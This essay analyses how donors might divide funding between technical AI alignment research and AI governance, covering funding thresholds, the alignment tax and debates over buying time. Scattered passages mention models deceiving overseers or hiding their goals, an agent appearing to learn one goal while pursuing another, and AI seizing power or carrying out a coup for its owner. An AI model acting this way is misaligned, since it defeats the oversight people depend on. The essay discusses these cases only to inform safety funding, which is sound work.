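Risk avoidance gives a donor no reason to hedge if the only outcomes that matter are catastrophe and survival. Under Buchak's theory, a higher chance of the better of two outcomes is always an improvement, so a risk-avoidant donor should do whatever makes survival most likely, just as an expected-value maximiser would. The desire to hedge affects the choice only if the donor also cares about differences within those categories, such as how many people a catastrophe would kill.

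Ambiguity, where a donor can't settle on a single probability, gives a better reason to split. Suppose a grant would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points in the right field and do nothing in the wrong one, and that half the grant would have half the effect. The donor puts the chance that technical research is the right field somewhere between 30% and 70%. Giving everything to either field then lowers the risk by an expected 0.6 to 1.4 points. Splitting the grant evenly lowers it by one point whichever field is right. By Buchak's reasoning, a donor who dislikes ambiguity should prefer to split.

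This works best for donors who care about the difference their own grants make. Donors who care about the total risk have to consider what everyone else has funded, and a small donor who wants the field to be better hedged should give everything to whichever side the field has neglected. Buchak makes a similar point about risk-avoidant donors who know that most other people are giving to one of the charities.

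### Campaigns that need a minimum size

A bill that falls one vote short has no legal effect, so the returns to a political campaign might not diminish from the start, but be zero up to some funding threshold and very large just beyond it. If a funder has $100 million and a campaign needs $60 million to succeed, dividing the money evenly between the campaign and technical research wastes the $50 million given to the campaign. The funder should give the campaign at least $60 million or nothing.

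Usually nobody knows where the threshold is, and this uncertainty makes expected returns smoother. *On not diversifying charity* uses the example of a charity that ships mosquito nets by the crate. Most donations don't pay for another crate, but any of them might, so each has a small chance of a large effect. Likewise, if the amount a campaign needs is equally likely to be anything from $20 million to $120 million, each million dollars within that range adds one percentage point to its chance of success.

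If the first $20 million spent on a governance campaign achieves nothing, a funder who tried governance with a $5 million grant would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the whole field was useless. When there may be thresholds like this, the funder has to compare more than the effect of the next dollar in each field. They also have to compare what a fully funded governance campaign would achieve with what the same money would achieve in technical research.

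It is uncertain how much of governance is like this. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, more than five times his total for American AI governance advocates. If advocates have to match the companies' strength to win anything, they are well below the threshold. But he points out that the companies would employ most of these lobbyists anyway to work on other issues, such as copyright and electricity. Advocates can also achieve things short of a new law. In two years his group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and, according to the former colleague, persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, though the colleague admits that nobody really knows what effect the group had. Much of its work went into relationships that might have mattered later, and most of that value was presumably lost when the group ran out of money.

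Technical research can have thresholds too. A laboratory may need expensive computing power before it can run any useful experiments, and a partial solution to alignment might not prevent a catastrophe.

### Work that makes things worse

Some safety work could increase the risk, which would undermine the premise that both fields reduce it. The usual worry about technical research is that methods for making models follow instructions also make them more useful, which attracts customers and investment. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn models that only continued a text into chatbots that millions of people pay for. If alignment research leads to dangerous systems sooner, that harm has to be subtracted from its benefits.

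One reply in defense of such research is that funders can choose projects with less commercial value, such as tests for whether a model is deceiving its overseers. A weaker reply is that companies would soon have developed the commercially valuable methods themselves, so the researchers caused little acceleration. If so, the researchers also deserve little credit for the safety benefits of those methods.

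The worry in governance is backlash, and a commenter on Green-Lowe's series argued that it had already happened. In the commenter's account, advocates had concentrated on the Biden administration, which had adopted some of their ideas, and Republicans who had been fairly neutral then turned against AI safety. Green-Lowe agreed that it had been careless to rely on an executive order that only one party supported, but he didn't think the damage was permanent. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

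A failed bill could also do harm by suggesting that the case for regulation is weak. The policy writer Anton Leicht raised this concern about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Green-Lowe answered that opponents will appear whenever advocates introduce a serious bill. A public relations firm needs only weeks to prepare a campaign, while a bill takes months to pass, so waiting wouldn't leave opponents unprepared. This argument is persuasive about the timing of opposition, but a clumsy first attempt could still make later ones harder.

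A field can merit some funding even if its projects might do harm. A campaign with a 70% chance of reducing the risk by one unit and a 30% chance of increasing it by one unit has an expected benefit of 0.4 units. The premise fails only if even the best available projects in a field are harmful on average. Otherwise, possible harm is a reason for funders to be more selective, and the former colleague says many already hold advocacy to a higher standard than research for this reason.

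### If companies pay for alignment research anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some alignment research, since customers want systems that follow instructions. Green-Lowe agreed with his reader that industry would adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invented them. If companies will also pay for the research, donors may do more good by funding governance.

The formula that favoured technical research for the first $900 million can give the opposite answer once company spending is included, even if the importance of the two fields is unchanged. Suppose companies spend $2 billion on alignment research regardless of what donors do, and that their research is as useful as any other. The marginal value of technical research then falls from 0.1 to about 0.005, while that of governance stays at 0.01. Under the formula, donors should give their first $110 million entirely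 to governance.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that company research is as useful as other alignment research. Companies have more reason to fund work that improves their current products than to look for problems that would delay a release. Work that makes a chatbot more obedient may not help with a system that hides its goals. A donor might still find neglected alignment projects even if total alignment spending is very large.

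Adoption also depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. If the tax is small, companies will probably accept it. If it is large, a company that accepts it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A company that takes a risk keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the danger, which weakens the incentive the reader pointed to in remarking that shares are worth nothing if everyone is dead. Green-Lowe makes the same point about early releases, and it limits his concession on adoption.

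AI companies are much less likely to pay for campaigns to restrict them than for technical alignment research. This is a good reason for donors to support governance, as long as they don't assume that every dollar a company labels "safety" replaces a dollar of donor funding.

### The case for putting governance first

Some people think governance should come before alignment research, not just alongside it. Michael Dickens, a donor, argued this in the forum post *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He sees a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers won't solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives, and considers policy work more promising. He is most optimistic about campaigning for governments to pause or slow AI development. A year later his ranking was mostly the same, and he described policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

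The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to a similar view. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI's new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI for a very long time. It still planned to do some alignment research, but doubted this research would have time to succeed unless policy changes provided more.

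One reply is that a low chance of success doesn't imply a low marginal value. In the earlier example of a problem that might cost from $10 million to $1 billion to solve, each doubling of spending had about a 15% chance of success. If a pessimist about alignment raised the upper limit to $100 billion, each doubling would still have a 7.5% chance. So someone can become much more pessimistic about how hard alignment is and still think extra funding is half as valuable as before. Governance has to be judged the same way, and a worldwide halt may be less likely than a solution to alignment.

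This reply doesn't fully address MIRI's worry about time. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, more money may not bring a solution much sooner, in which case the marginal value of funding is low. But a pause would achieve little if nobody used it to make progress, so the two kinds of work partly depend on each other.

The claim about neglect depends on which groups are compared. McAleese counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, but Green-Lowe counts 56 American advocates, whom technical researchers worldwide outnumber by more than ten to one. If returns are logarithmic and people in the two groups are otherwise comparable, the next advocate would do more good than the next technical researcher as long as advocacy as a field is at least a tenth as productive as technical research. For governance as a whole, the threshold would be five-sixths. Dickens's case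 is therefore much stronger for lobbying than for more policy research, and he and Green-Lowe agree on this.

### When a funder should support both

Projects within a field vary enormously in quality, and this gives large funders a better reason to support both fields than a smooth curve of diminishing returns does. Suppose the best alignment projects achieve 100 units of benefit per million dollars and the worst achieve one, while the best governance projects achieve ten and the worst achieve a tenth of a unit. Alignment's best projects are ten times better than governance's best, and the same is true of the worst. But once a funder has paid for every alignment project that achieves more than ten units per million dollars, it should fund the best governance project next.

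If a funder has rejected a governance proposal that is better than the weakest alignment grant it is about to make, it should fund the governance proposal instead, unless that project needs more than the funder can give or is likely to do harm. The same applies if it has rejected an alignment proposal that is better than its weakest governance grant. An organisation that makes hundreds of millions of dollars in grants each year would probably find good uses for money in both fields. It has to keep comparing individual grants, because one good governance proposal shows that governance deserves some money, but not whether it deserves 5% of the budget or half.

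## Whether each kind of work needs the other

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. A smoke alarm and a fire brigade are complements because an alarm does more good if somebody responds to it, while two alarms in the same room are substitutes. Whether alignment research and governance are complements or substitutes depends on what it takes to avoid a catastrophe, and the answer can reverse a funder's priorities.

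### Two models of success

Let p be the chance that researchers find a safety method in time. Let q be the chance that governance gets every dangerous developer either to use such a method or to stop. If avoiding a catastrophe takes both, and the two are independent, then

chance of success = p · q

In this joint model, alignment research and governance are complements. In a backup model, either is enough. Here q has to stand for something more ambitious: the chance that governance averts a catastrophe without any safety method, perhaps through a permanent worldwide ban. A catastrophe then happens only if both fail, so

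chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the two are substitutes. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.1:

| | Joint model | Backup model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Gain from five more points of p | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gain from five more points of q | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Better governance helps only when research succeeds in the joint model, and only when research fails in the backup model. Because p is one half, these are equally likely, so better governance is worth the same in both. Better research is worth little in the joint model, because governance fails nine times out of ten and research then does no good. It is worth much more in the backup model, where those are the cases in which research helps. If the same money buys five points of either, a funder should choose governance in the joint model and research in the backup model. The choice would change in the joint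 model only if a point of q cost more than five times as much as a point of p, and in the backup model only if a point of p cost more than 1.8 times as much as a point of q.

Nate Soares of MIRI holds an extreme version of the joint model. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he listed more than a dozen things that have to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They cover the state of the world, technical alignment, and the organisation that builds the system. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. But he accepted that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that success on one item makes success on the others more likely, since all of them depend on how competent humanity is.

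That correlation matters in both models. If governance succeeded only when research also did, the chance of success in the joint model would rise from 5% to 10%. In the backup model it would fall from 55% to 50%, because a backup is less useful if it tends to fail when the thing it backs up fails.

Other writers start from the backup model. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes three ways to avoid disaster: AI progress hits a technical obstacle, alignment turns out to be easy, or governments impose a moratorium. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems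 that lack such goals. Häggström points out that the routes can combine. For example, a technical obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers the decades they need to solve a moderately hard alignment problem.

### Why a solution to alignment might not be enough

The backup model assumes that solving alignment ends the danger. Otto Barten disputes this in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), arguing that one safe system does not stop other people from building unsafe ones. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the same point in *The second system problem*, where a careful developer solves alignment and builds a harmless AI, then a sloppy developer who is impressed by it builds another without the precautions, and everyone dies.

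Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called his answer to this problem a pivotal act. The first aligned system would do something drastic to prevent anyone from ever building an unaligned one. His toy example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. Barten sees no sign that the leading companies plan anything of the kind. Without a pivotal act, he thinks, safety has to come from regulation that can keep dangerous actors away from advanced AI, which governments would need even if alignment were solved. If they could enforce it against everyone, including the leading companies, humanity could survive without ever solving alignment.

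His argument fits neither model exactly, but a more general formula covers all three cases. Let s be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if researchers find a safety method, and h the chance if they don't. Then

chance of success = p · s + (1 − p) · h

The joint model sets s to q and h to zero, and the backup model sets s to 1 and h to q. Raising p by five percentage points raises the chance of survival by 0.05 · (s − h), so the value of alignment research depends on how much a solution would improve humanity's chances. Barten in effect claims that s and h are about equal, because the same regulation decides the outcome either way. If so, alignment research does nothing for survival, although he thinks it could still bring economic growth and cure diseases.

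This goes too far, because s is probably higher than h. Companies that could sell a safe product would have less reason to fight a ban on unsafe ones than a ban on everything. Aligned systems could also help inspectors catch violations, a possibility Barten raises. If s is 0.3 and h is 0.1, raising p by five percentage points is worth 0.01, which is twice its value in the joint model's example but less than a quarter of its value in the backup model's.

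A commenter on Barten's post made a more ambitious case for a high s, arguing that aligned AI could defend everyone against later, misaligned AI. An aligned system with a head start could build such a large industrial base, partly from resources in space, that a latecomer with equally good technology could not catch up. The defenders could find software flaws before attackers did, block engineered diseases with detection and physical barriers, and send many interceptors against each missile. On this view, a world with real alignment would hardly need a ban.

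Barten replied that a system aligned with people would have to wait for their permission to build such a base, and that most people would be too frightened to give it. He also thought AI might become able to take over the world before it could industrialise space. Another objection, raised in the discussion of the forum post *Six thoughts on AI safety*, is that the defenders would need a timely answer to every dangerous technology. Dynomight adds that many ways of making an AI safe would make it a poor guard. A system that only answers questions, or that its developers keep in a sealed environment, cannot do much about a rival that lacks those limits.

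The defence argument therefore depends on a long head start, or on safety barely reducing effectiveness. A long head start is unlikely in the race Häggström describes among a few companies.

Even a decade without a catastrophe would not settle the matter, since somebody could build an unsafe system in the eleventh year. To end this perpetual risk, whoever controls the most powerful AI would have to meet four conditions:

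- Exclusivity: people who would cause a disaster cannot get control of such systems.
- Benevolence: those in control want a good and lasting future, and don't pursue malicious or short-sighted aims.
- Stability: nobody overthrows them, and they don't become worse over time.
- Alignment: their systems do what they intend.

Alignment research mainly helps with the last of these. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 41%, and a perfect solution to alignment would raise that only to 51%. Exclusivity and benevolence also conflict to some degree, because a small group can exclude outsiders more easily but is harder for them to hold to account.

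Meeting all four conditions forever is a demanding standard, though, and most of it is not specific to AI. People have always had to keep destructive technology away from malicious people and stop governments from decaying. Solving alignment could remove the most urgent danger and leave time for politics to change before the next one, which would be very valuable even if perpetual risk remained.

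### The alignment tax

The alignment tax on a safe system includes extra computing power, developers' time, money and lost performance. At one extreme, described in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the system worse at some task, a development tax is the expense of aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must attempt every task twice to match an unaligned one, the tax is 100%. Leike gives 40% for a model that must make four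 attempts at a tenth of its tasks, but the extra computing power is 30%, because one of those four attempts would have happened anyway.

Researchers more often compare test scores before and after safety training, which is how *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax. The results vary widely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), researchers trained a model on people's preferences in eight runs and measured its performance on three tasks. It lost 30 points on a routing task, 3.5 on producing structured data, and about half a point on extraction, which was too little to detect reliably. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming an unavoidable loss. All of these figures concern present methods, and none measures how much performance would be lost in aligning a system that could take over the world.

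According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax, through technical research, and getting developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. Suppose a safe system costs 20% more than an unsafe one, and competition lets developers absorb only 5%. Research that halves the tax to 10% would not be enough alone for developers to adopt the safe system. Nor would a rule that lets them absorb 10% by imposing the same cost on most rivals. Together they would lead to adoption, so the two kinds of work are complements in this case. But if research cut the tax to 4%, developers could absorb it without the rule, and research would substitute for governance.

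How much governance a safety method needs may also change as AI advances. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures the safety tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capabilities, and lets it vary with how capable the technology is. Some problems have lasting solutions, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, while others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance brings new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax at its peak probably matters most for coordination. Coordination should be fairly easy if safety never requires more than 0.1% of what developers spend on capabilities, but it would have to be extraordinary if safety at some stage requires a thousand times as much. A low safety tax today therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will be able to afford safety at the most dangerous stage.

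*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, another forum post, proposes keeping the tax low by using expensive, very safe systems only for the less than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If a safe system costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of tasks, the total bill rises by only 9%. This works only if developers know in advance which tasks are dangerous and the cheaper systems can't cause a catastrophe while doing the other 99%.

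### When one developer refuses

Green-Lowe's reader took the opposing view, that developers would adopt a solution with a low alignment tax without any pressure from governments. Some evidence supports this. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to base models of similar size, which were trained only to continue text, so for those customers the alignment tax was negative. In one comparison, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

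Ease of adoption also depends on how a method fits into existing work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will adopt safety techniques more readily when they are simple and reduce performance only slightly. Its technique adds synthetic text to a model's training data, requires no new algorithms, and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

Safety restrictions can make a product less popular with customers. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, spread more widely. Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too. Still, he thinks even a 10% loss of performance from safety measures might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

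Suppose researchers have found a cheap safety method, ten developers can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 95% chance of adopting the method voluntarily. On average, only one developer in twenty refuses, but the chance that all ten adopt it is about 60%. Even if each has a 99% chance, at least one refuses about one time in ten. Where a single unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the least careful developer, and the average adoption rate is a poor guide to what that developer will do.

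A refusal isn't always fatal, because the refuser may be too far behind to build anything dangerous, or the other developers' systems may contain what it builds. Suppose p is 0.5, voluntary adoption is complete 60% of the time, and safe systems can contain what a refuser builds half the time. Then s is 0.8 without any governance, and the chance of success is 40%. Governance that always stopped refusers would raise it to 50%. If safe systems could never contain what a refuser builds, the chance would be 30% without governance and still 50% with it. A method that developers readily adopt considerably reduces the need for governance but doesn't remove it.

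Whether a developer refuses depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example of two countries racing to superintelligence. Each country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If its rival is rushing, a country has a strong reason to rush too. If its rival is going slowly, rushing gives the country a 50% chance of surviving in a world it leads, while restraint gives it a 90% chance of surviving in a shared one. It should then rush only if it values the shared world less than five-ninths as much as the one it leads.

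In a game like this, agreement is easier than in a classic arms race because neither side gains by breaking it. The same logic applies to adopting a burdensome safety method. But Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, notes that this logic fails for a developer that doesn't believe the risk is real. Such a developer would rush regardless of what others did and wouldn't want an agreement. Lowering the alignment tax helps because the developer may adopt a less burdensome method for commercial reasons, but if it doesn't, someone has to stop it.

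### Which model fits which threat

The joint model fits best where many developers could each cause a catastrophe and at least one is careless or unconvinced. It also fits cases of malicious use, since a safety method doesn't protect anyone once a user removes it.

If only a few cautious developers can build dangerous systems, and the main danger is that none of them knows how to control what it builds, they would use a safety method as soon as they had one. The chance of success would then be close to p, so research deserves priority. These assumptions are more accurate while only a handful of companies are at the frontier than after the technology spreads.

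The backup model, in which either kind of work can make up for the failure of the other, holds only to the extent that aligned systems can protect everyone from unaligned ones, or that a ban can last without a safety method to replace it. There are reasons to doubt that governance alone can sustain such a ban.

Preventing people from using obedient AI to seize power depends mostly on governance. Alignment does little to stop them and could help them, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out a coup for its owner. *Alignment is not all you need* treats the distribution of power as a separate problem that would remain even if the world successfully coordinated to deploy only aligned systems. Häggström would not want companies to proceed to superintelligence as soon as alignment was solved, partly because of this danger.

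### Dependence as a reason to fund both

The four-premise argument for funding both kinds of work needs diminishing returns, but an argument from dependence doesn't. To see the difference, suppose returns are constant, so that every $100 million buys five more points of either p or q. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1 as before, a funder with $400 million could produce these chances of success:

| Use of $400 million | Joint model | Backup model |
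|---|---|---|
| All to alignment research | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Half to each | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| All to governance | 0.15 | 0.65 |

In the joint model, the funder should give everything to governance until q equals p, which would take $800 million, and then split any further money equally between governance and research. In the backup model, the funder should give everything to research, and would have no reason to fund both unless returns diminished.

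Dependence is often the stronger reason to fund both fields because it holds even when one is much more productive than the other. Under diminishing returns alone, technical research received the first $900 million when it was ten times as productive. In the joint model, if p and q both start at zero and rise in proportion to spending, giving either field nothing leaves no chance of success, and the best division is half and half even if a dollar raises p ten times as much as q.

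In practice neither field starts from zero, so their dependence on each other is mostly a reason to fund whichever is further behind, and an individual donor may still have good reason to give to only one. It is also no reason to fund a field where money makes no difference. If q is 0.1 and no campaign could raise it, funding research is the only way to improve the odds, however little that achieves. Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint, but he disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to give up on technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. He thinks serious technical effort is worthwhile even if alignment is hard, especially effort to make automated alignment researchers safe. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he counts safety progress, risk evaluation and the ability to restrain development as three separate parts of a civilisation's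 competence to handle the alignment problem.

A funder who can't tell which model is right can average them. With equal confidence in each, five more points of either p or q raise the average by 0.025 in the running example. Greater confidence in the joint model would favour governance if points of p and q cost the same. Their costs may differ, because q in the backup model is the chance of averting a catastrophe without a safety method, and a grant that raises the chance of universal adoption by five points might raise the chance of a permanent ban by much less.

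## The case for buying time instead of doing research

Delaying dangerous AI through governance might help technical research so much that many researchers should switch to it. A delay gives every safety researcher more time to work, so someone who can bring one about may add more research than they could do themselves.

### Four kinds of delay

"Buying time" can mean at least four things. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system in 36 months and its closest rival would build one in 42.

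Slowing the whole field delays both dates. If government limits on training runs delay every company by a year, the danger arrives in month 48.

Slowing only the leading AI company usually gains less time than slowing all of them. If the leader would build dangerous AI in month 36 and its closest rival in month 42, delaying the leader by four months gains four months. Delaying it by twelve gains only six, because the rival still gets there in month 42, and it puts a possibly less careful company in front. The gain can't exceed the leader's lead unless the rival has been relying on the leader's work and slows down too.

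Delaying a single release may not delay the more capable models that follow. A company that tests a model for three more months before selling it can meanwhile use the model to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Outsiders still get three more months to prepare, and the tests may reveal a reason not to release the model.

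A four-month delay is more useful in month 35 than today, because researchers will know more by then and can experiment on systems that are close to the dangerous ones. A leader that uses up its lead by slowing down today will have none left in month 35.

### The 2022 proposal

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published a forum post called *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They had previously encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but had changed their minds. They thought about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and 20% on buying time, and they recommended an even split. Among community builders, who recruit people to the field, they wanted the share working on buying time to rise from 10% to 30%.

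Much of the work they proposed was technical, and little of it involved governments, which they said they knew less about. They wanted researchers to turn theoretical worries into experiments, as one paper had done when it showed that a trained agent can appear to learn one goal while learning another. They also wanted more conversations with staff at AI companies, and more tests for dangerous behaviour like those Beth Barnes's evaluations team (later METR) was developing. They thought a company would slow down when its staff took the risk of catastrophe seriously and had something concrete to do about it. It might then publish fewer of its methods, agree with rivals not to race, or hold back a model that failed a test.

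The main attraction of delay was that each year of it gives the whole field another year to work. Larsen and colleagues thought time at the end would be especially valuable because the field would be larger and understand the problem better, and researchers would know which kind of system they had to make safe. They might also have capable AI assistants, which could make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. A general slowdown that began in 2022 would provide more calendar time but not the last two advantages.

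Extra time also helps with research that has to happen in sequence, which extra money or staff may not speed up much.

Larsen and colleagues also thought that more people were suited to buying time than to alignment research. Many people who would never invent a new approach to alignment could still run a good experiment or explain the problem clearly to an engineer. They thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delayed AI by a day would also give the best researchers an extra day to work.

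Finally, they expected a side benefit, which was that a company worried about catastrophe would be willing to accept a higher alignment tax and might move some of its own staff to safety. They saw plenty of room for improvement, because they gave OpenAI or DeepMind only about a 20% chance of using each of a set of recommended safety measures if either built artificial general intelligence within a few years.

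All this assumed that such systems were 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would have less reason to want a delay.

### How long the delay has to be

A commenter called Emrik turned the multiplier effect into a rule. Suppose an average researcher could either do alignment research for the n years until dangerous AI arrives or spend those years delaying it by m years. There are p researchers, each doing one unit of research a year. The person's own research would add n units, while the delay would give p people m more years each. Delay is better if

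m · p > n

With 300 researchers and ten years to go, m has to be more than 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. Strictly, p should be 299, because the person who switches won't be doing research in the extra time, but this changes the answer by only about an hour. With the roughly 600 technical staff McAleese counted for 2025, about six days would be enough.

A decade of one person's work has to achieve twelve days of delay, or about 29 hours for each year of work.

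In a rough, unpublished estimate that they were still revising, Larsen and colleagues put the yield from an hour of a researcher's time spent on buying time at 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research. Ignoring the quality adjustment and spreading the gain over 300 people, each hour of work would delay AI by 18 to 60 seconds. The break-even point is 12 seconds. Without the calculation behind the estimate, nobody else can check how they got from an hour of outreach or testing to a delay.

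Emrik's rule is for one person switching, and each person would have to buy more time if many switched at once. Suppose 240 of the 300 researchers work directly on alignment, and 90 of them move to buying time to produce the recommended even split. The remaining 150 would need 16 years to do what 240 would have done in ten. The 90 would therefore have to delay AI by six years, or 24 days each, just to make up for the research they had stopped doing.

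That assumes everyone is equally productive, which Larsen and colleagues deny. If ten of the 240 are 100 times as productive as the rest, and the 90 who switch are all typical researchers, the 90 together need to delay AI by only nine and a half months. But if the 90 include one of the ten by mistake, the necessary delay rises to about 1.8 years. Larsen and colleagues think it is extremely hard to tell which of the top tenth of junior researchers will become exceptional, so such mistakes are likely. They advised people with promising ideas to stay in research, and most wanted to move those who had tried for years without finding any.

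### Linch's reply

Akash Wasil also posted the essay on the EA Forum, where a reader called Linch strongly agreed with it on one intuition and strongly disagreed on another, more quantitative one. Linch guessed that perhaps 300 people were working on alignment research and 30,000 were trying to advance AI capabilities. On a naive view, buying time would then be 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so it would be the better choice only for someone 100 times better at it than at research.

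One more person increases alignment research by 1/300. If the same person could cancel the work of one average capability researcher, they would slow capabilities by only 1/30,000. Over ten years, that is a delay of about three hours, but Emrik's rule requires 12 days.

One commenter thought that only about 30 safety researchers and 3,000 capability researchers were really advancing their fields. The ratio is the same, but it is easier to imagine the other 270 safety researchers influencing 3,000 people than 30,000. Another argued that the number of capability researchers cancels out because it makes research and delay equally difficult. The number doesn't change the value of a delay that has already happened, since an extra month is worth the same to alignment researchers however many people were slowed down, but it may still affect how hard that month is to obtain.

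The disagreement is therefore about how much capability work one person can prevent. To justify switching from research, a person has to prevent as much work as 100 average capability researchers would do in the same time. Suppose someone spends a year persuading a company with 1,000 such researchers to stop for six weeks. That prevents about 115 person-years of work, which is just enough if rivals don't make up the difference. If persuading the company takes ten people a year, each prevents fewer than 12 person-years, so they should have stayed in research.

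Laws and agreements can have far more leverage than individual persuasion, because a limit on computing power applies to every researcher at a company, persuaded or not. But restrictions also provoke opposition. One commenter in the same thread expected a request to stop building AI to meet more resistance as more people's livelihoods came to depend on it, but thought companies would adopt a cheap alignment method willingly, perhaps even gratefully. Someone replied that as the number of AI researchers grows, a good argument can also reach more people, and systematic governance has more impact.

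The 1.5 to 5 hours and the hundredfold disadvantage are both estimates. Linch's figure is a useful starting point for someone with no special access to the people who decide how fast AI advances. It is too pessimistic for someone whose test results could stop a training run, and Larsen and colleagues mostly had in mind people who might reach that position.

### When buying time shortens it

Emrik's rule also assumes that m is positive. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the three had published their post, replied that many attempts to buy time make AI arrive sooner. He argued that many people who hear that AI will be powerful and dangerous will want to help build it so that they have a say in how it is used. He also thought that safety-minded people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly sped up the companies' work.

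A few failures like these could outweigh many successes. If nine projects each delay AI by a week and a tenth attracts enough investment to bring it forward by three months, AI arrives about four weeks sooner overall.

Habryka was just as worried about how advocacy would affect the people who took it up. He expected them to be tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain political power, which would drive away people of integrity and confuse everyone about what alignment is. He thought efforts to win over machine learning researchers had already produced bad papers that distorted the arguments to suit their audience. Some readers concluded that existing training methods had solved alignment.

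A reader asked why people shouldn't sacrifice a little integrity while the world is at stake and go back to normal afterwards. Habryka answered that somebody still has to solve alignment, which requires unusually clear thinking. A movement that controls billions of dollars also attracts people who want to redirect the money, and those people will be harder to resist once the movement's members have stopped trusting each other's reasoning. Another commenter added that dishonesty is a poor way to gain power, because people give power to those they expect not to abuse it.

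Habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own career, and he was excited about more people doing it, but the idea of a community of 10,000 people trying it at once terrified him. He expected most of the harm to come from people without a detailed understanding of AI, which undermines the argument that buying time suits those who are not exceptional at research. One sceptical commenter suggested that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the more ambitious kinds of work.

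Larsen and colleagues replied in a second post, *Ways to buy time*. They agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and wanted people to understand those concerns deeply before starting this kind of work. They added that the most important projects don't always need the most people. One or two very good teams could organise all the necessary meetings between companies, while five or more could work on demonstrating alignment failures. They thought projects unlikely to do harm were the best place for large numbers of newcomers.

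This is a sensible answer, but it makes the proposal less radical. If most of the people who switch run experiments on how models fail, much of their work would be alignment research under another name. One critical commenter thought that half of the listed projects did harm if people did them badly, and that the other half were excellent but safety and governance teams inside AI companies were already doing them and were better placed to do them.

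Slowing careful companies could also let a careless one take the lead, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against the proposal. The three guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They believed most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they were willing to accept a lower chance that developers would use a solution in return for a higher chance of finding one.

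A delay can raise or lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a safety method in time, the method has an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe, and catastrophe is certain without it. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 16%. Now suppose a delay raises the chance of finding the method to 30% but puts a less careful company in the lead, which makes the method less likely to work. If the method is then 60% likely to prevent catastrophe, the overall chance rises to 18%. If it is only 50% likely to do so, the overall chance falls to 15%.

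### Which people, and which decisions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more practical complaint with Larsen in a conversation moderated by Wasil. The post made him picture people spreading the word about AI risk at random. He thought 80% of the value lay in working out which people should make which decisions and contacting them. Similarly, someone selling software to hospitals does better to find out who buys it at each hospital than to advertise in medical magazines.

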